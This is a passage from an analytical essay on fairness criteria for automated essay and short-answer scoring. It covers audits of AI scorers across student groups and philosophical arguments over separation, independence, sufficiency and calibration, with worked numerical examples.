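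Badola and colleagues found that adding the synthetic essays reduced over-scoring, and they conclude that such essays can reduce bias. However, there is no sign that the essays made scoring more equal across groups. Every group had been over-scored by about the same amount to begin with, and the gap between the highest and lowest group was 0.03 standard deviations before and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards. White students' average error also fell, although none of the added essays imitated white students. The test set included only 98 essays by Asian students, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. The audit also reports how well the scorer agreed with human raters for each group, but it does not compare students with the same human rating.

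Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, varied the mix of real students in the training data. They used short answers to 21 questions from California's grade 8 science test, each marked 0, 1 or 2. About 15% of the students were English learners. For each question, they trained BERT on four equal-sized sets of answers: from English learners only, from other students only, from both in their natural proportions, and from both in equal numbers. They then compared the gap between the two groups' average machine scores with the gap in human scores.

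For ten questions with only about 200 answers from English learners, the typical human gap was 0.49 points. The version trained on the natural mix had a gap of 0.47, the balanced version 0.37 and the version trained only on English learners 0.14. The last of these agreed with human marks only 54% of the time, compared with 76% for the first two, and inaccurate scorers often give everyone similar marks, which narrows the gap between any two groups. The balanced version's smaller gap is harder to interpret, because that version was about as accurate as the one trained on the natural mix but gave English learners higher marks, relative to other students, than human raters did. Someone who wanted independence would welcome the smaller gap, while Guo and colleagues treat any departure from the human gap as a distortion.

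They found no significant distortion for questions with about 1,000 or 30,000 answers from English learners, and concluded that enough training data removes the problem. The evidence for the 1,000-answer case is weak because it covers only five questions. Even if the machine's gap is larger than the human one on all five, the smallest p-value their test can produce is 0.0625, so it could not have found a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Like Badola and colleagues, they did not compare groups at equal human rating. They compared accuracy between the training sets, but not between the groups of students.

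### Which criterion does each audit test?

| Audit | Groups | What it bears on | Compared at equal human rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Economic status and four others | Accuracy, average error, separation | On one of the three measures from the speech study |
| Kwako and Ormerod | Sex, race and three others | Separation, averages only | Yes |
| Huang and Wilson | English learners | Accuracy, average error, separation | On one of three measures |
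| *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* | Sex, race and others | Separation, grade by grade | For true positive rates only |
| Gayed | 11 first languages | Separation | Within three broad bands |
| *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* | Sex, language | Accuracy, average error, separation | On one of three measures |
| Badola and colleagues | Race | Accuracy, average error | No |
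| Guo and colleagues | English learners | Average error | No |

These audits take differences in the human ratings as given and test whether the machine adds to them, so none requires machine scores to satisfy independence. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* comes closest to doing so, because it also tried to predict the human marks from demographic information alone and treated success as a possible sign of bias. The predictions were poor on most topics, with a kappa below 0.4. Even a good prediction would not show whether the raters were prejudiced or the groups wrote differently.

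In this literature, "bias" and "fairness" do not always refer to groups. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, define bias as a model's average signed error over all essays. On one set of 24,728 essays, it ranged from −0.05 marks for a version of Llama 3.1 to −1.47 for a version of GPT-OSS, though the two were given different instructions. A model that is too strict with everyone by the same amount can still satisfy separation. Kucia and colleagues suggest estimating this error from a small set of human-marked essays and correcting for it. Adding the same correction to every mark would leave any gap between groups unchanged.

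*Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (Debelak and Ziegler, 2026) defines fairness by subgroup, as similar accuracy in every group and an average signed error close to zero. A scorer could meet this standard and still treat equally rated essays differently depending on the writer's group, as long as the errors balanced out. A scorer that treated equally rated essays alike could also fail it.

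A study of short answers shows how the second mistake could happen. Gurin Schleifer and Ariely (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, found that AI scorers agreed well with humans on fully correct and fully incorrect answers, but much less on those in between. The drop was largest for language models that had seen only a few marked examples, and it shrank as models got more data for the task. Suppose a scorer is right about 95% of the fully correct and fully incorrect answers and 70% of the partly correct ones, in both groups. If 20% of group a's answers and 60% of group b's are partly correct, its accuracy is 90% for group a and 80% for group b. An auditor who compared only those two figures might look for the cause in how group b writes, when the scorer needs to mark partly correct answers better for everyone.

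## Should scores meet these criteria at all?

A mark measures how good an essay is. A university that uses marks to award places is also distributing something scarce, and different standards apply to that. When a mark is used only as a measure, there is a strong case for requiring separation and a weak one for requiring independence, unless there is reason to distrust the human ratings behind it. The case for independence is stronger when people compete for places, because it then matters how the groups came to differ. It is harder to say which criteria forecasts such as predicted grades should meet, since luck affects what people go on to achieve.

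### Measuring and allocating

In *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, Beigang (2022) argues that "algorithmic fairness" covers two problems, one about predictions and one about decisions. A prediction is meant to be accurate, and it goes wrong when it contains systematic errors about some group. A decision distributes a good, so principles of distributive justice apply to it. Only predictions can be assessed for accuracy, and Beigang thinks the moral standards for predictions and decisions differ too.

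A university can accept that an essay deserves a 3.9 and still admit the student who wrote it over an applicant whose essay earned a 4.1, because the first student went to a much worse school. Raising the mark to 4.2 would have the same effect on admission, but it would also mislead a teacher who uses the mark to plan lessons.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, makes a similar point about road pricing. A city that charges drivers at rush hour reduces traffic but burdens poorer commuters. It could exempt them, which weakens the scheme, or keep the full charge and cut income tax for low earners. Hedden admits that the better remedy may be politically impossible, or beyond the control of whoever designs the algorithm. A company that sells an essay scorer, for instance, controls the marks but not the admissions policy.

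Others doubt that a prediction can be fair or unfair by itself. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, hold that fairness concerns the consequences of decisions. Lazar and Stone's *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) disagrees, arguing that predictive models can themselves be just or unjust. They call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people. That worry seems weaker for exam marks than for most predictions, because the mark on a certificate is itself something the student gains or loses.

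### When should every group get the same distribution of marks?

The testing profession objects to independence because it would hide real differences in skill. English learners write weaker English essays on average because they are still learning the language. If a scorer gave them the same distribution of marks as everyone else, a school that offers language support to students with low marks would miss many of those who need it. Under the 2014 edition of the main American testing standards, scores should reflect the same skill in everyone, and irrelevant characteristics should neither help nor harm anyone, but results need not be equal.

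In the Golden Rule case of 1984, an insurance company argued that an ETS exam for licensing insurance agents was unfair because Black candidates passed less often. Nobody can tell from a gap in pass rates alone whether the exam measured anyone's ability inaccurately.

Independence makes more sense if the human ratings are wrong. Sorelle Friedler and colleagues separated what people can observe, such as recorded grades, from what they would like to know, such as the grades students would have received without discrimination. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, summarise two opposite assumptions from that work:

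- "What you see is what you get": the observations reflect the real quantity accurately, so an observed gap between groups is a real gap.
- "We're all equal": the groups do not differ in the real quantity, so an observed gap comes from the way people were treated or measured.

Under the second assumption, independence follows from separation. Let Q be the quality that the rubric is meant to reward. If a scorer treats essays of equal quality alike, then

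P(S ≥ c | A = a) = Σ P(S ≥ c | Q = q) × P(Q = q | A = a),

where the sum runs over all levels of quality. If quality has the same distribution in every group, so do the scores. An auditor who is confident that the groups write equally well, but who distrusts the ratings, can therefore use independence to check for unequal treatment that the ratings would hide. Passing the check proves little, since random marks would pass it too.

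"We're all equal" can mean that two groups write equally good essays now, or that they would have done so with equally good schooling. Only the first is a reason to change marks. Suppose group b's average rating is half a mark below group a's:

| Source of the half-mark gap | The mark | The award of places |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' prejudice | Add half a mark to group b's essays | Use the corrected mark |
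| Worse schooling | Leave it alone | Consider what each student had to overcome |
| 0.1 from prejudice, 0.4 from schooling | Add 0.1 marks | Do both |

Neither of Friedler and colleagues' assumptions is true in the last row. Dunkelau and Duong describe an intermediate assumption, by Samuel Yeom and Michael Tschantz, that a share α of the observed gap is real. In this row α is 0.8. Experiments in which raters see the same essay under different names can help to estimate the part of the gap due to prejudice, but they cannot show how much of the rest is due to injustice or how far a university should compensate for it.

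Yeom and Tschantz also proved that a model that satisfies demographic parity never increases the real disparity between groups. A model that satisfies equalised odds has the same guarantee if the observations are accurate, but it can amplify disparities if the groups are really equal, because it treats people alike only if their *recorded* outcomes are alike.

### Equal marks for equal work, or the same meaning for equal marks?

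Separation and sufficiency can both be defended as treating like cases alike. Under separation, equally able people should expect equal marks whatever their group, while under sufficiency, equal marks should mean the same thing for every group. An imperfect scorer can rarely satisfy both criteria when the groups differ in ability.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, defends the sufficiency side with an example about grading. Students in a course belong to one of two discussion sections, and every paper deserves either an A or a B:

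| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the grader gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given by mistake | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

In each section, 20% of the Bs are mistakes, so a B means the same in both. Filbert, a student in Section 2 who deserved an A but got a B, complains that he would have been safer in Section 1. Long replies that the grader would have treated his paper the same way there. Filbert can complain about the mistake, but he has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, so he has no complaint on behalf of Section 2.

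Whether Long's reply works depends on why the rates differ. If the grader ignores sections, Section 2's A papers must be harder to recognise, perhaps because more of them are borderline. Filbert's paper would then have got a B in either section, and the reply works. But the rates could also differ because the grader expects less of Section 2 and so gives its doubtful papers a B. In that case Filbert's paper would have got a higher grade in Section 1.

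The group-aware score in the earlier essay model works like the second grader. It gives students in group a higher marks than equally able students in group b, so a student in group b has a reason to prefer being in group a. Under the group-blind score, which satisfies separation, the student has no such reason. Long's test therefore supports separation here, even though Long meant it as an argument against comparing error rates.

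*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) adapts Long's example to make the conflict extreme. A grader marks papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students, giving an A to three of the Buddhists and 300 of the Muslims. In both groups, two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are correct. But only 2% of the Buddhists who deserve an A get one, compared with more than 99% of the Muslims who do.

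To decide which criterion applies, they ask what benefits or harms people and what justifies giving some people more of it than others. Their principle is that people with an equal justification should have the same expected benefit in every group:

E[U | J = j, G = g] = E[U | J = j, G = g′],

where U is the benefit, J the justification and G the group. For an exam, the benefit is the mark and the justification is the quality of the work, which leads to separation. Their own example is a city that gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early. They think sufficiency is right for a company that recommends amateurs for a drive in a racing car. There the benefit or harm is what happens on the track, so people who get the same recommendation should face the same risk.

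This principle fits scores well because what it requires depends on how people use the scores. It concerns only expected benefits, so if every mark is worth the same to a student, it requires equal average marks for equally good essays, which is weaker than full separation. If only passing matters, it requires equal pass rates for equally good essays at the actual cut-off.

It also suggests why both criteria seem compelling. A student wants the same chance of a good mark as others who wrote equally well, while a university reading the mark wants it to be equally good evidence about every applicant. For an exam, the student's claim seems stronger, since the student suffers most from a mistake and cannot choose another examiner. Sufficiency matters more for a predicted grade that a student relies on to choose a course.

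### Which groups count?

*Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) proves that any deterministic procedure that makes mistakes gives the members of some morally arbitrary group a worse chance of getting what they deserve. For example, if a scorer always marks down essays that contain a certain harmless phrase, the people who use that phrase are such a group.

Loi and colleagues therefore limit their principle to socially salient groups, such as those defined by race or sex, where membership shapes how people interact in many areas of life. If people born on odd dates get slightly lower marks than equally good writers born on even dates, the result is undeserved but not unfair in their sense. They defend this distinction mostly by appealing to intuition. They expect readers to see something wrong if courts convict 30% of innocent Black defendants and 20% of innocent white ones,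 even if race does not cause the difference.

### The dispute of the 1960s and 1970s

Researchers on admission tests had the same argument about continuous scores half a century earlier. Under Cleary's criterion, a test was fair if a single line predicted later performance equally well for every group. In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that such a test can still disadvantage the lower-scoring group as a whole, because the gap in test scores can exceed the gap in later performance. He wanted each group's share of places to be proportional to its share of people who would succeed.

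In the same year Richard Darlington wrote the competing definitions as conditions on correlations. With ρ for a correlation, A for group, S for score and Y for later performance, they are:

- ρ(A,S) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(S,Y), which corresponds to Cleary's criterion;
- ρ(A,S) = ρ(A,Y), which corresponds to Thorndike's;
- ρ(A,S) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(S,Y), a linear version of separation;
- ρ(A,S) = 0, a linear version of independence.

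All four criteria agree if the groups perform equally well, because ρ(A,Y) is then zero. If the groups perform differently, even a perfect test, with ρ(S,Y) = 1, meets only the first three.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose later performance is normally distributed in two groups with equal spread, and group b's average is half a standard deviation below group a's. Within each group, the test correlates at 0.8 with performance. The college sets its cut-off so that half of group a gets in. It defines success so that half of group a would succeed, which means 31% of group b would.

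| Definition the test meets | Gap in test scores (standard deviations) | Share of group b admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 0.625 | 27% |
| Thorndike | 0.5 | 31% |
| Separation | 0.4 | 34% |
| Independence | 0 | 50% |

A college could thus admit from about a quarter to half of group b and call its test fair, depending on the definition it chose. Darlington concluded that choosing a definition is a value judgement, and suggested that colleges state openly how much predicted performance they would give up to admit more people from a disadvantaged group.

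Nancy Cole's 1973 version required that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group. Hardt and colleagues named this requirement "equal opportunity" in 2016.

In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick pointed out that several of these definitions conflict with the same definitions applied to rejection. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from group a would succeed, and 30 of 100 from group b. A college that takes 25 and 15 of them satisfies Thorndike's definition, with one place for every two people who would succeed. But it rejects 75 people from group a, where 50 would fail, and 85 from group b, where 70 would fail. That is 1.5 rejections for each person who would fail in group a and about 1.2 in group b, so the college violates the equivalent rule for rejection. Petersen and Novick saw no reason to prefer fair selection to fair rejection. They recommended assigning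 values to the possible outcomes and choosing the cut-offs with the highest expected value.

Long's account of fairness is similar. If wrongly admitting someone is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting someone, a college should admit people whose chance of success is above 75%. It should use a different threshold for a group only if mistakes harm that group more or less than others. This is a theory of allocation, though, and it gives little guidance on what mark an essay should get.

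### Hedden's coins

Hedden's argument against equalised odds starts from a prediction that seems beyond reproach. Everyone gets a coin at random, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts whether each person's coin will land heads by reading the label. It reports the label as a risk score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm ignores the rooms. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

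| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score when the coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score when it lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

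The algorithm violates equalised odds, both balance conditions and demographic parity, even though heads are equally common in the two rooms. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of the others is necessary for a fair prediction, but allows that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the label on a coin is a fact about that coin alone, whereas most predictions about people rely on data about others. A car insurer can set someone's premium from that person's own driving record, or from the records of drivers of the same age and sex. They think the second practice needs a special justification, because it fails to treat the person as an individual. Equalised odds might be part of that justification, if it keeps the harm caused by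 mistakes proportionate across groups.

This shows at most that equalised odds could be necessary for such predictions, and Viganò and colleagues do not claim to know which criterion is necessary. It also does not address another version of Hedden's argument, in which borrowers are randomly assigned to two rooms. The error rates of any well-calibrated algorithm for predicting loan defaults, including one that learned from other people's loans, can differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

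Loi and colleagues' principle provides a better reply, since people randomly assigned to rooms do not form socially salient groups. Hedden acknowledges that race and sex differ from rooms in this respect, but holds that one counterexample is enough to refute a necessary condition. The counterexample does refute the claim that equalised odds must hold for all groups, but not the narrower claim that it must hold for socially salient ones.

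Philosophers have also questioned calibration, the one criterion Hedden does not reject. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that we do not ordinarily think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lily Hu objects that unless a score is perfectly accurate, one calibrated for men and women will be uncalibrated for some other group its subjects belong to, so it cannot "mean the same thing" regardless of group. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose replacing calibration with a weaker condition, called spanning, that can hold alongside equalised odds.

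### Does the coin argument apply to marks?

Hedden's algorithm fails equalised odds because the target is the outcome of the toss. It would not fail if the target were the coin's bias. Everyone with a 0.75 coin gets a score of 0.75 in both rooms, so separation would hold. An essay's true score is like the bias, and a single human rating is like the outcome of a toss. A machine that reported every true score exactly would satisfy separation, so Hedden's example is no reason to reject separation as a standard for marks.

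The problem comes back when an auditor has only the ratings. Suppose true scores average 3.5 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in group a and 0.5 in group b, and raters' errors have a variance of 0.5. A machine that reports true scores exactly would produce these averages:

| Human rating | Average machine score, group a | Average machine score, group b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
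| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The machine appears to favour group a by half a mark at the top of the scale and group b by half a mark at the bottom. As in the coin example, the groups have equal averages, and the false violation comes from differences in spread.

A second rater can mark the same essay, which makes it possible to correct for rater error, whereas Hedden's coins can't be tossed twice. For essay marks, then, the coin argument is a warning against audits that skip this correction.

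The objection to separation is stronger when the score is a forecast. A student with an even chance of a B or a C in the final exam gets one of them partly by luck. Judging the predicted grade by separation, with the actual grade as the target, penalises the forecaster for not foreseeing that luck. Sufficiency is a safer standard, as is separation with the student's expected grade as the target. An auditor would have to estimate the expected grade, because each student gets only one actual grade.

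### Identical essays with different marks

Methods that use group membership to assign marks can give identical essays different marks. This is hard to defend when a mark is presented as a judgement of the essay.

The best defence of adjusting scores by group is that a machine grades an essay from measured features, and those measurements may be wrong. If it gives every essay in group b one grade too few because it counts a dialect as bad grammar, adding the grade back makes equally good essays equal again. Students with the same machine grade may then get different marks, but only because their essays differed in quality. The defence fails for members of group b who do not write in the dialect, because they would get a bonus they do not need. Correcting the grammar feature would raise the grades of exactly those essays that were wrongly marked down.

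Sufficiency can require group-aware scores too. In another of Hedden's examples, the coins have no labels. Everyone in one room has a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and everyone in the other has one with a 30% chance. A score can be calibrated in both rooms only if it depends on which room a person is in. Hedden would rather give up blindness to group membership than calibration. That seems reasonable for a forecast, but in essay marking it would mean lowering a good student's mark because other members of the student's group write badly.

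### Random marks

Tang and Zhang construct a yes-or-no case in which no deterministic rule satisfies equalised odds. In their experiments, a partly random classifier came much closer to satisfying it than a deterministic one of similar accuracy. But if chance decides whether an essay gets a 3 or a 4, the examiner cannot point to anything in the essay that explains which mark it got.

Defenders can reply that marking is already partly random, since a student's result depends on who reads the essay. Examiners try to reduce that error, however. Lotteries are also an accepted way to share places among equally good applicants, but losing a lottery is not a measure of the applicant, whereas deducting marks at random means knowingly misreporting the quality of the work. Loi and colleagues accept that a lottery, though fair between groups, tends to give people what they do not deserve.

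With scores, unlike yes-or-no decisions, the school can compromise by reporting the average of the possible marks instead of drawing one at random. If the random marks satisfied separation, equally good essays in the two groups still get the same reported mark on average. However, the reported marks may not satisfy full separation, and if only a pass mark counts, equally good essays may pass at different rates in the two groups.

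### Making marks worse for one group

Some of the repairs described earlier equalise errors by making marks less accurate for the better-measured group, here group a. Long points out that equalising error rates in the grading example would mean raising grades in one section or lowering them in the other for reasons unrelated to the papers. In a pass-or-fail exam, making group a's marks less accurate does not help group b.

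When places are limited, making group a's evidence less reliable can help group b. Suppose two equally large groups are equally able, but the evidence has a reliability of 0.8 in group a and 0.5 in group b. A university makes the best estimate of everyone's ability and admits the top tenth. Group b's weaker evidence keeps its estimates closer to the average, so fewer of them are very high. The university admits 12.6% of group a and 7.4% of group b. If it made group a's evidence as unreliable as group b's, it would admit 10% of each.

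So levelling down is not always pointless, but it would mean the university chooses worse students. Asking group b for more evidence, such as a second essay, would also narrow the gap, and would find more of the able students in group b. Levelling down is defensible only if getting more evidence is impossible or takes too long, and even then the university could adjust its admissions decisions instead of the marks.

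*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives a related example from college admissions, in which any of several popular fairness criteria would produce a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than the college could get by pursuing diversity and preparation directly. One of the criteria would require the college to admit everyone with the same probability.

### Equal errors, unequal harm

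A scorer can also treat equally good essays alike and do more harm to one group. In the essay model, where true scores average 3.75 in group a and 3.25 in group b, imagine a scorer that gives every essay exactly half a mark too little. Separation holds, and the average error is the same in both groups. These are the students who wrongly fail:

| Pass mark | Out of 1,000 in group a | Out of 1,000 in group b |
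|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 121 | 175 |
| 4.5 | 121 | 66 |

Group b suffers more at the low pass mark and group a at the high one, because the error changes the result only for students who deserve a score just above the pass mark. Failing may also harm some students more than others, for instance if they cannot afford to resit.

Critics of separation can fairly say that it does not account for all this. Defenders of separation can answer that the scorer's fault is the missing half mark, and that restoring it removes the harm to both groups. Where errors are unavoidable, a school can have borderline essays marked again or offer free resits. Under Long's argument about thresholds, it could also set a lower pass mark for students whom a wrongful fail would harm more. These three measures change how the school uses the marks without changing what the marks mean.

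### Predicting which students need help

The argument for equalised odds is different when a university predicts performance to offer support. Dunkelau and Duong consider systems that predict which students will fail without help. Students have not applied for anything, so it is best for those who are struggling to be flagged and for the rest to be left alone. A correct prediction is therefore best for everyone, and equalised odds always permits a perfect predictor.

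Equalised odds also directs more help to the group that needs more. Suppose that without help, 20 of 100 students in group a and 40 of 100 in group b would fail. In both groups, a system flags 75% of the students who would fail and 10% of the others, which makes 23 students in group a and 36 in group b. If support prevents half of the failures among flagged students, the failure rates fall to 12.5% and 25%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.5. Demographic parity would require the university to flag equal numbers, and so to pass over students in group b or flag students in group a unnecessarily. For a system that predicts grade averages, the corresponding requirement is separation, which means that students heading for the same average should have the same distribution of predictions in both groups.

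Dunkelau and Duong also argue that "what you see is what you get" is the right assumption for such systems, even though grading may be biased. A student's early grades, once recorded, affect the final average. The argument is convincing if the aim is to predict who will fail under the present grading. It does not justify using the predictions as marks, because the predictions would repeat any bias in the grades. A student whom teachers mark down unfairly may well need help, but that help should include a fairer mark.

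They list other limits. Equalised odds usually requires different thresholds for different groups, which may be illegal, and it does nothing about biased grading. In one study they cite, students cared about how the benefits were distributed, which fits demographic parity better. Their argument also depends on the university offering something useful to the students it flags. If it used the same predictions to turn applicants away, a correct prediction of failure would no longer be the best result for the applicant.
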